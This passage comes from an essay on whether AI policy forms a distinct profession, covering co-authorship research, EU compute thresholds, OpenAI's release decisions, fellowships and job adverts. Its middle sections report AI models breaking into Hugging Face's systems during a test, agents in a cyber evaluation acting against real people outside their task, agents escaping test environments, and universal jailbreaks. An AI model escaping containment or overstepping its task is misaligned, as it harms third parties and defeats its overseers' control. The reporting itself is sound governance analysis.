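Schiff's chapter is for a *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, so the publisher presumably expects the subject to have readers. But a handbook collects the views of many specialists and doesn't set out what every student should know, as a textbook does. Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has a chapter on governance but also covers other subjects. Reading lists partly make up for the lack of a standard text, though they can create a canon only for the people who use them. One course assigned parts of Dafoe's agenda in its fourth week. HAIST's *Policy Papers*, a list from a student group on AI safety at Harvard, recommends work from public policy, law,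 corporate governance and economics that bears on the risks of advanced AI.

Degrees in AI policy are at an early stage. Brundage's (2019) doctoral dissertation on AI governance started from responsible research and innovation, an existing approach to managing the social effects of new technology. Schiff works in a political science department. The University of Cambridge has a part-time master's degree in AI ethics and society, but its title does not suggest professional training in policy. Policy analysis was an interdisciplinary subject before it had many degrees of its own. The lack of AI policy degrees is therefore weaker evidence against a distinct body of knowledge than the lack of agreement on what those degrees should teach.

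### Researchers on safety and ethics

Even if AI policy has its own body of knowledge, the people who work in the field may not share it. The most detailed evidence comes from two groups of researchers whose work influences policy. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep advanced systems reliable and under human control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study discrimination and other harms from systems already in use.

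For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve publication venues in machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched for 216 keywords associated with safety or ethics, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

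Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the proportion of its keywords that came from the safety list, then combined these scores for each author. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. They mainly measured homophily, the tendency to work with one's own group, and found that 83.1% of links joined two people from the same group. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about 50%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

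There probably is a divide, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. Just over half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists. Someone who has written only on safety cannot have written a paper with someone who has written only on ethics, because the joint paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. Every link between the groups must therefore include an author who has written on both, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one side.

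The method also tends to put co-authors in the same group, whatever their reasons for working together, because their scores are partly based on the same paper. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rearranged the links, but neither comparison removes this effect. The figure for two other specialisms, such as computer vision and speech recognition, would be a useful comparison.

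Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors would connect. An appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Mind the Gap!* gives these results:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of the pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random, which suggests some separation. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected, so ethics research may itself consist of several groups that rarely work together. When chains can have up to seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

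Roytburg and Miller emphasise how much the links between the two groups depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. The figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

The study is only indirect evidence about AI policy. Its ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a GovAI paper on regulating dangerous models might count as ethics, although GovAI has closer ties to the safety community. Roytburg and Miller left out journals and preprints, and the conferences they covered do not publish the law reviews and institute reports where much of the policy research appears. They also acknowledge that co-authorship does not show who reads whose work. Lobbyists and officials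 who publish nothing do not appear in the network.

### Different canons and priorities

The two groups of researchers also start from different books and papers. In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety research began with arguments about superintelligent machines by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned those concerns into a technical programme. Ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. One of its central papers, *Gender Shades*, found that commercial systems for classifying faces were less accurate for darker-skinned women. Dafoe's agenda recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an overview of the issues in AI governance, but many people who came to the subject through *Gender Shades* would recommend something else.

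These canons encourage different policy priorities. People who worry most about losing control of advanced AI may want governments to test new models for dangerous abilities and limit the computing power available for training. People who worry most about discrimination may want audits of the software that employers and police forces already use, with a right of appeal for those it affects. Roytburg and Miller report that ethics researchers usually complain that speculation about catastrophe diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, and that researchers with an engineering background usually reply that demands for justice are often too vague to build into a system.

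Roytburg and Miller argue that governments receive incomplete advice as a result. They say that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics omits long-term catastrophic risks. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it, because their network contains no data on policy documents.

Different standards of evidence are a bigger obstacle to a single profession than different priorities, which do not prevent one by themselves. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers look for catastrophic failures by attacking a model, while ethics researchers study a system together with the people and organisations that use it, and the two sets of standards hardly overlap. If practitioners cannot agree on what would show that a system is acceptable, they will struggle to agree on who is competent to judge it.

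### The comparison with medicine and law

Someone who thinks AI policy is a profession can reply that medicine and law have rival schools too. Some psychiatrists prefer drugs and others psychotherapy, and judges disagree about how to interpret a constitution, but people still regard medicine and law as single professions.

The reply is right that disagreement alone proves little. But within each profession, the people who disagree share a core of knowledge and some ways of settling a question. The psychiatrists studied the same anatomy and passed similar medical examinations before they specialised. The judges cite the same statutes and precedents and accept that a higher court can overrule them.

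For the comparison to hold, AI policy would need a core of knowledge that practitioners of every school had to master. They would have to understand how developers train, test and release models, and which laws already apply. They would also have to know what a test for dangerous abilities or an audit for discrimination can establish, and when a result is too weak to justify a rule. Researchers from GovAI and the AI Now Institute could test whether such a core exists by marking the same examination. If they mostly agreed on which answers showed incompetence, that would be evidence of a shared core, even if they disagreed about which policy was best.

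Some of the material for such a core already exists. Roytburg and Miller point out that safety researchers who try to interpret a model's inner workings and ethics researchers who want automated decisions to be transparent face much the same problem. Both kinds of specialist also have to understand the EU's AI Act. Rival schools of medicine have shared a core while disagreeing about treatment. In the late nineteenth century, several American states, including Illinois, had medical licensing boards with both orthodox and homeopathic members. These boards examined candidates from both schools in subjects such as anatomy and physiology, and left out therapeutics or dealt with it separately.

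Such a core would also exclude many people who now work on AI policy. Policy researchers and officials at the testing bodies might pass the examination with some preparation. OpenAI's new state lobbyists might fail it and still be good at their jobs, because the company hired them mainly for their political experience and contacts. A profession based on this knowledge would probably consist of analysts and technical advisers and leave out most government affairs staff.

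## How AI policy work and technical safety work divide the labour

Engineers can claim much of the knowledge specific to AI policy. Technical safety work is research and engineering to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure their dangerous abilities. The people who do it supply most of the facts behind rules on advanced AI. Abbott would ask which group has jurisdiction over which problem, meaning whose answer everyone else accepts. This is easier to see by tracing who makes each decision in one rule and one model release than by looking at job titles.

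### A rule about computing power

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Legislators wanted to identify these models before anyone had tested them, so they chose a measure developers know in advance, the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

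Engineers can estimate the total from two numbers. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

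A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is close in size to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. Its total is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the European threshold, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission. The same model would fall well below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Engineers in Brussels and Sacramento would agree on the arithmetic, but legislators cannot calculate the right threshold, because the choice depends on how much risk they will tolerate and how many companies they are willing to burden.

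| Step | Kind of decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Show that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable | Technical | AI researchers |
| Make computation the trigger and set the number | Political | EU legislators |
| Decide which operations count towards the total | Legal, with technical advice | Legislators, then the Commission |
| Estimate the total for a particular model | Technical | The developer's engineers |
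| Notify the Commission, or argue that the model is an exception | Legal | The developer's lawyers, with evidence from engineers |
| Accept or reject that argument | Legal, with technical advice | The Commission |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Technical | The developer's staff and outside evaluators |
| Change the threshold later | Political, with technical advice | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

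Deciding which operations count is where legal and technical knowledge are hardest to separate. The formula covers only the model's passes through its training text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, and producing those attempts also takes computation. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes methods meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A lawyer who relied on the formula could therefore undercount, as could an engineer who had not read the preamble.

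### Why computation became a weaker guide

Training computation matters to legislators only as a sign of what a model can do, and it has become a less reliable one. When OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025, it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities at a much lower cost. A model can also do more once somebody connects it to software tools. For this reason OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main set of rules on dangerous abilities, treats any single measurement of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

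OpenAI now keeps two sets of rules. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with European and Californian law, so that framework has to use the legal thresholds for computation. The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on them. OpenAI's technical staff were well placed to see the problem with the thresholds, because they test models after each improvement. The company also has an interest here, since it may prefer its own tests to a number that legislators choose.

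Policy researchers also saw the problem, and did not just hear about it from engineers. In a 2024 paper for GovAI, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The AI Act partly works this way, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

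Even a good threshold needs a reliable number to compare with it, and at present the developer supplies that number. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out that regulators could not verify whether a company was training a large model. They mentioned chips that limit or report their own computations as one possible solution.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Company safety frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and defines a High and a Critical level of ability in each area. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

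Specialists design the tests. For biological weapons, subject experts wrote evaluations covering five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. Staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's safety leaders, which can recommend a release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.

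At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they appoint makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the members of its safety group for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The safety staff therefore have jurisdiction over the measurement but only an advisory role on the release. They cannot block a release the way an airline pilot can refuse to take off in an aircraft the pilot thinks is unsafe.

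Policy staff are hard to find in this procedure. For the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) summarised its safety work, describing a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous abilities, research teams that work on reliability, and platform safety teams that write and enforce the usage rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the people who may propose changes to it, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The list includes nobody from global affairs or policy research, unless they belong to the executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department oversees the updates, and this task is secure because the law now requires such a framework.

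AI policy has more influence on the content of the rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is close to the definition in California's law. It defines loss of control partly as conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. That wording also comes from the statute, and OpenAI's engineers have to devise tests for it. People who write and negotiate bills can therefore affect what a company measures without attending its safety meetings.

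### The Astra case

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and announced that it would rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That estimate was a purely technical judgement, made by the people best qualified to make it.

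*Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI published the model's system card two days later. The company had written the threshold, run most of the tests, interpreted the results and chosen the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026 sets out procedures for three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If a research model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work and alerts security staff. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1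 Astra, until they met its standards.

These changes give engineers, and software that engineers wrote, more power to interrupt training. They may also gain more power over releases, depending on how OpenAI rewrites the decision rules. The November procedures extend the safety group's role to handling disagreements over whether to tell the public about an incident. In many companies, lawyers or communications staff would handle that question.

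Four technical organisations that study or test AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, also began assessments inside OpenAI in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Auditors have similar rules, but theirs come largely from professional bodies and regulators, whereas OpenAI, the company being assessed, published these.

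### What a government evaluator can decide

The UK AI Security Institute has more control over its tests than an outside assessor working on OpenAI's premises, but it tests companies' models by agreement and cannot block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how well people can monitor it. The government's results therefore appear in a document that the company controls.

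The institute does decide when the experiments it designs are too dangerous. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. Its staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, helped. The institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

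Technical safety researchers are more cautious about judging what risk the public should accept. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. When the first edition came out in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that it was "not intended to make policy recommendations". In one exercise, the institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single tricks that defeat a model's safeguards whatever the forbidden request. They needed minutes with an earlier generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. The testers can measure that time, but somebody else has to decide whether several hours is long enough.

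This restraint may be hard to sustain. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A regulator would have to say which results are unacceptable, and companies might then be less willing to give it early access to their models.

The power to compel a company lies mainly with legislators, regulators and courts. The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Engineers will have to testify in such a case, but the court will decide it.

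### Technical AI governance

Some specialists work between these two groups in technical AI governance, which uses technical analysis and tools to help people make or enforce rules for AI. In their 2024 position paper, Reuel and colleagues compared official documents from the EU, the United States and China with what machine learning researchers could do, and found that many of the rules depended on tools that did not exist or did not work well.

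Their examples cover the whole life of a model. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data, but researchers have no agreed definition of fairness to guide what developers measure. The EU and the United States both required tests of advanced models, though many risks had no test, and it was uncertain whether existing tests measured what they were supposed to. American officials wanted ways to identify AI-generated content. Watermarks had improved, but content without one remained hard to detect. A Chinese regulation required companies that recommend content to "actively transmit positive energy", but the available training methods could not guarantee that a model would keep to any given set of values.

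Reuel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on the missing tools and that governing institutions should employ more technical experts. They did not think technology could settle everything, because decisions about AI also involve values. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a longer paper from the same year by Reuel, Bucknall and many co-authors, turned the argument into a research programme. It sorts the open problems by what people who govern AI need to be able to do, such as assess a system, obtain access to it, verify a developer's claims and keep a model secure. Both papers are proposals for what should exist, so they are weaker evidence that a body of specialists already existed.

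Since then, researchers have made more progress on measuring and monitoring models than on verifying what developers do in secret. The AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap was four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An official considering whether to restrict a closed model needs that figure because it indicates how long a restriction would delay the spread of the same abilities.

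OpenAI's new monitoring system also partly answers Dafoe's question about how much of a burden safety places on a developer. Constantin reports that the system checks a model's internal activity at every token, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computation. That figure covers one safeguard at one company, and it may fall. But a legislator who wants to require such monitoring can now ask whether 20% is too much, which is a better question than whether developers can afford safety in general.

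Another development is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. None of this work would reveal a training run that a developer chose to hide, so the problem Reuel and colleagues identified in the EU threshold remains.

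### A separate occupation

One account treats AI policy as a separate occupation that uses technical findings, much as an economist in a finance ministry uses figures from the statistics office. The compute threshold supports this account, since engineers estimate the total compute and other people choose the limit. The institute's practice of reporting results without recommending a policy supports it too. McAleese's staff counts also fit this account, since they give separate totals for technical and non-technical work.

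Policy and technical staff each depend on the other for something they cannot produce themselves. Policy staff depend on technical staff for facts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident in its proposals on cyber defence. Another OpenAI policy statement quotes Pachocki's call for "extreme caution", presumably because a warning from the chief scientist carries more weight than one from a lobbyist. Technical staff depend on policy work for authority and access. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and try to make them fail. Without such a rule, an evaluator needs an invitation from the developer. OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

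Architects and structural engineers depend on each other in a similar way and remain separate occupations. But an architect has recognised authority over a building's design, while AI policy specialists had no such authority over the non-technical decisions about Astra and the compute threshold. Those decisions belonged to executives, legislators, lawyers and officials, some of whom AI policy specialists advised and may have persuaded. The evidence for a boundary around technical work is clearer than the evidence that AI policy has its own jurisdiction outside it.

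### A branch of AI safety

Others regard policy as one branch of a single AI safety field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count proposals for governing AI as part of the field. They propose defining AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Under that definition, a new test for dangerous abilities and a proposal for licensing developers both count as AI safety research.

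Careers and funding offer some evidence that the two kinds of work overlap. Brundage moved between policy research and preparing OpenAI's system cards, and Open Philanthropy funded both technical and policy work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the boundary matters in practice because it influences whom politicians treat as experts and invite into public debate. If the technical field excluded policy researchers, politicians might listen to them less, and the same could happen to technical researchers excluded from the policy field.

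Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the definition they think would be best, and they acknowledge that many people in AI safety do not follow it. They quote CSET's definition of AI safety as "an area of machine learning research", which would leave out most of CSET's own policy analysts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preferred definition is too broad, because it includes research on bias, privacy, misinformation and economic harm. It would put the AI Now Institute and a laboratory that studies runaway AI in one field, although the two organisations' staff have different training and often disagree about what to do.

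A shared aim can hold together a field or an epistemic community, but it does not show that the members have the same occupation. Traffic police and car designers, for example, may both want to prevent road deaths, but they do different jobs. Much AI policy also has aims other than safety. Preventing harm from AI is at most part of the purpose of Anthropic's work on household energy bills and OpenAI's campaign for uniform state laws.

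### A hybrid specialism

A new specialism may instead be forming between policy and technical work. The AI Security Institute describes its work as "rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance", which covers both. In the compute and Astra cases, somebody who understands both fields has to decide which operations count under the Act, turn a crime in a statute into a test for a model, and explain to a minister what a 40-fold improvement does and does not establish. A lawyer and an engineer could do these things together, but each would first have to learn a good deal of the other's subject. The mixed research teams at the Anthropic Institute suggest that companies also see some value in combining the two.

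The main difficulty for this account is that employers still tend to hire people who work between policy and technical safety as engineers and scientists. Britain's allowance for technical staff and NIST's advert for a computer scientist to develop guidelines are examples. Reuel and colleagues also wrote for a machine learning conference and urged AI researchers to get involved in governance. Abbott might read their paper as one occupation's claim to part of another's territory. If the claim succeeds, technical AI governance could become a branch of computer science, much as forensic accounting, which serves the courts, is a branch of accounting.

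The account of two separate occupations best fits the evidence on legislation and lobbying. The hybrid account fits better for evaluations and the rules that depend on them, although probably few people do this work and most of them come from the technical side. Patent attorneys, who need to understand both inventions and the law, show that a hybrid occupation can last. They have their own examinations and a recognised right to represent inventors. But patent offices helped create that occupation by deciding who could act before them, while the AI Act does not require any particular qualification to prepare a developer's notification or safety tests.

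## How people enter AI policy and what jobs they move between

Unlike patent attorneys, people who work on AI policy do not have to pass an examination. But several institutes now run short fellowships for people who want to enter the field, and thousands apply each year. If most newcomers came through these programmes and then stayed, AI policy would have a regular entry route and lasting careers, two signs of a settled occupation. The evidence on whether they do is patchy, and much of it comes from the organisations that run the programmes.

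### The training fellowships

GovAI's fellowship lasts three months. Fellows explore the subject for two weeks, choose a research question with a supervisor, and then work on it full time, with weekly meetings. GovAI also arranges seminars, workshops and Q&A sessions with specialists. Fellows may produce a report, a journal article or an op-ed. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, applicants need no particular degree, and both promising undergraduates and people with established careers can apply.

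Candidates for GovAI's fellowships submit a written application and take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Those who pass do a paid work test, then a final interview with reference checks. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 fellows, although its director gives the number as 74. That is one place for every 220 to 240 applications.

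These stages mostly test general ability, which is reasonable for a training programme. American law schools also use a reasoning test to choose students, but they then teach them for three years, and most graduates have to pass a bar examination before they can practise. A GovAI fellowship lasts three months, and fellows leave with a piece of research and some contacts.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, runs a similar programme that begins with two weeks in Washington. Fellows then work with a mentor for ten weeks, in Washington, in London or remotely. Some write a research paper, while others do applied work, such as organising a policy workshop or helping to assess grant applications. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* asks above all for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI, and applicants need no experience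 in policy or technology. More than half of the previous cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. They may have needed more time to finish their projects, or an income while they looked for a job.

Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce is for people who are mid-career or later. Participants work unpaid in teams of four, each with a team leader and an outside expert. Arcadia Impact recruited experts for its summer 2026 projects from the UK AI Security Institute, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere.

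One of the summer teams compared the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. The team's paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Each member was scheduled to work eight hours a week for twelve weeks, a total of 96 hours, or less than three weeks of full-time work. Either they worked far longer than that, or people with experience in other fields can produce useful AI policy research after very little specialised training. They also had help from more than a dozen outsiders, who checked the findings for particular jurisdictions.

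| Programme | Time | Money | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months, full time | $21,000 | Anyone from undergraduates to experienced professionals |
| GovAI, London, applied track | 3 months, full time | £12,000 | People in communications, operations, policy and similar work |
| IAPS | 3 months, usually full time | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | People from any background who want a career in AI policy |
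| Arcadia Impact Taskforce | 12 weeks, 8 hours a week | Unpaid | Mid-career and senior professionals |
| Imperial College London | 9 months, 6 to 8 hours a month | Fellows pay £1,500 | Senior civil and public servants |

IAPS expects to take up to 45 people in spring 2027, and GovAI planned for about 100 across its two cities in 2026. A Rutgers careers page lists the IAPS stipends for summer 2026 as $15,000 and $22,000, and the lower one has risen by a fifth in less than a year. IAPS may be competing with GovAI for the same candidates.

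The Imperial College London programme has a similar name but a different purpose. Imperial teaches serving officials about the role of AI in the public sector, and presumably expects them to return to running hospitals or tax offices with a better understanding of it. On that view, AI is a subject that people in an existing occupation need to learn about, whereas GovAI, IAPS and Arcadia Impact want people to change careers.

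### Selection by purpose

The programmes also select people for what they want to achieve. Applicants to the Taskforce must be committed to reducing catastrophic and systemic risks from advanced AI. The Taskforce uses their written answers to assess motivation, awareness of those risks and clarity of reasoning. *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce 2026* (Ogar, 2026) quotes the organisers as saying that the programme is "not about general AI risk, corporate AI compliance & AI ethics". GovAI looks for people with a serious interest in using their careers to help with the transition to advanced AI.

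Some routes into AI policy select people by shared purpose, so someone whose main concern is discrimination in welfare software would do better to apply elsewhere. Medical schools, by contrast, do not ask applicants which diseases matter most. Entry by shared purpose is closer to Haas's account of an epistemic community, whose members look for work that fits their principles, than to entry into a profession. The Taskforce is the clearest example of this kind of entry. GovAI's Washington programme recruits across party lines, and its staff, affiliates and alumni include people who have worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

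### Where the fellows go

About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate school, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows from 2025 have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, LawAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. IAPS also names employers, including RAND and the Future of Life Institute, but does not say how many fellows each hired.

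If the 2025 fellows follow the same pattern, about 49 of them will settle in AI governance, roughly a tenth of the 500 people McAleese estimates do non-technical work on AI safety. Fellowships are starting to look like a normal way to get a job in the field, at least at research institutes.

The 60% figure needs some caution because one year is a short time and GovAI used its own definition of a job in AI governance. GovAI also chose people who already wanted this career and had beaten hundreds of other applicants, so many might have entered AI policy anyway. A fairer test would compare the fellows with candidates who were turned down after the final interview. If nearly as many of those candidates found jobs in AI policy, the fellowship would help its fellows but do little to determine who enters the field.

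Low acceptance rates are not evidence of controlled entry either. Someone rejected by GovAI can still apply to a think tank, whereas nobody can become a doctor without getting into a medical school.

### Entry through law, technology or lobbying

Fellows usually already have an earlier qualification. GovAI's list of useful backgrounds includes public policy, economics, cybersecurity and Chinese studies. Severin Field had a master's degree in computer science and had been an engineer at Intel before becoming a fellow at IAPS. Yvette Bourcicot had more than twenty years' experience in national security and technology policy, most recently as a senior civilian official in the US Army. At IAPS she worked on putting state AI safety laws into practice. Although Field and Bourcicot went through the same programme, they would not have been hired for the same job before it, and probably not after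 it either.

The three-month fellowship can help people apply an existing skill to AI, introduce them to employers and support them financially in the meantime. It was too short to teach Bourcicot how government works or Field how to program. The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, now also offers this kind of help separately from those placements. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises mentoring, policy training, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 in career funding for each participant. Participants' possible next steps include graduate school, so Horizon evidently sees a degree as one way into AI policy.

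A law degree qualifies people for a wider range of jobs than a fellowship does. Amanda El-Dakhakhni studied law at Yale, held legal and policy posts in the Senate, a federal prosecutor's office and the White House, and then advised technology companies including Uber and the driverless car company Cruise. El-Dakhakhni is now a director at IAPS and mentors its fellows. A lawyer with that record could find good work outside AI policy, so a law degree is less risky than a fellowship but also makes it easier to leave the field.

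Technical training leads more directly to jobs at the government bodies that test AI systems. A technical doctorate typically takes four years or more, much longer than a fellowship, and most of that time goes on a narrow research problem unconnected to policy. But it gives employers a credential they can check, and someone with a doctorate in machine learning can also return to research or industry.

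Neither route seems necessary for company lobbying, judging by OpenAI's hires from Amazon and Meta. Some fellows go to AI companies, but GovAI does not list the jobs they do there, and they may be more likely to join research or safety teams.

There are several regular ways into AI policy, and different employers favour different ones. This does not meet the test, which requires a route that different kinds of employers accept. The fellowships come closest, because institutes, companies and governments have all hired from them.

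But a fellowship does not always lead to work specific to AI policy. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, past projects on that track have included organising events, designing a brand strategy for an AI safety organisation and automating office tasks.

### The privacy job adverts

Job adverts provide evidence about the market that does not depend on the training programmes. The most detailed recent study of adverts covers privacy, a related field. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) searched LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025 for American adverts using 29 phrases, such as "privacy analyst" and "privacy lawyer". Of the 2,254 adverts they collected, they kept the 1,143 whose descriptions mentioned privacy duties.

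Of these adverts, 51% mentioned artificial intelligence, but only 68, about 6%, had "AI" in the job title. Several of those titles added AI to an established job, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Yener and colleagues then used a program to sort the adverts into 18 topics by similarity of meaning. AI language appeared in several topics, including data governance, legal work and risk monitoring. The researchers concluded that employers are mostly adding AI governance to existing privacy jobs.

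The program did find two small topics that centre on AI, however. One, with 3.85% of the adverts, is about monitoring the risks of AI models, and the other, with 1.75%, is about legal advice on AI products. Together they account for about 64 adverts. The conclusion that AI language is spread across topics "rather than forming a distinct occupational cluster" therefore seems slightly too strong. The two topics may reflect the beginnings of a specialism, or just similar wording in adverts from a few consulting firms and technology companies.

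The figures could also exaggerate the connection between privacy and AI. One of the 29 search phrases was "data privacy and ai governance", which would have brought in some of the titles that mention AI. Yener and colleagues had no comparison group of adverts for other professional jobs. If half of all adverts for accountants or project managers also mentioned AI in the summer of 2025, the 51% figure would not be evidence of a special connection between privacy and AI.

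The study notes that its sample, built from privacy job titles, leaves out AI governance jobs that employers advertise separately. It therefore cannot show whether a separate occupation is forming elsewhere, and it does not prove that AI governance is just a part of privacy work.

The study has even less bearing on AI policy, because nearly all of these jobs involve one employer's compliance with the law. The adverts rarely mentioned policy-related degrees. Public policy came up 16 times, political science twice and international relations once, compared with 227 times for computer science and related engineering degrees and 74 for law.

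### Data on AI policy jobs themselves

In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues at Purdue University and CSET used more than four million adverts for AI-related work from 2018 to 2023, which the labour market firm Lightcast had compiled. Over 100,000 adverts a year listed skills in AI ethics or governance, with the highest concentrations in finance and the information sector. The researchers also found that ethics and governance jobs required different mixtures of skills, and treated the two as separate professions.

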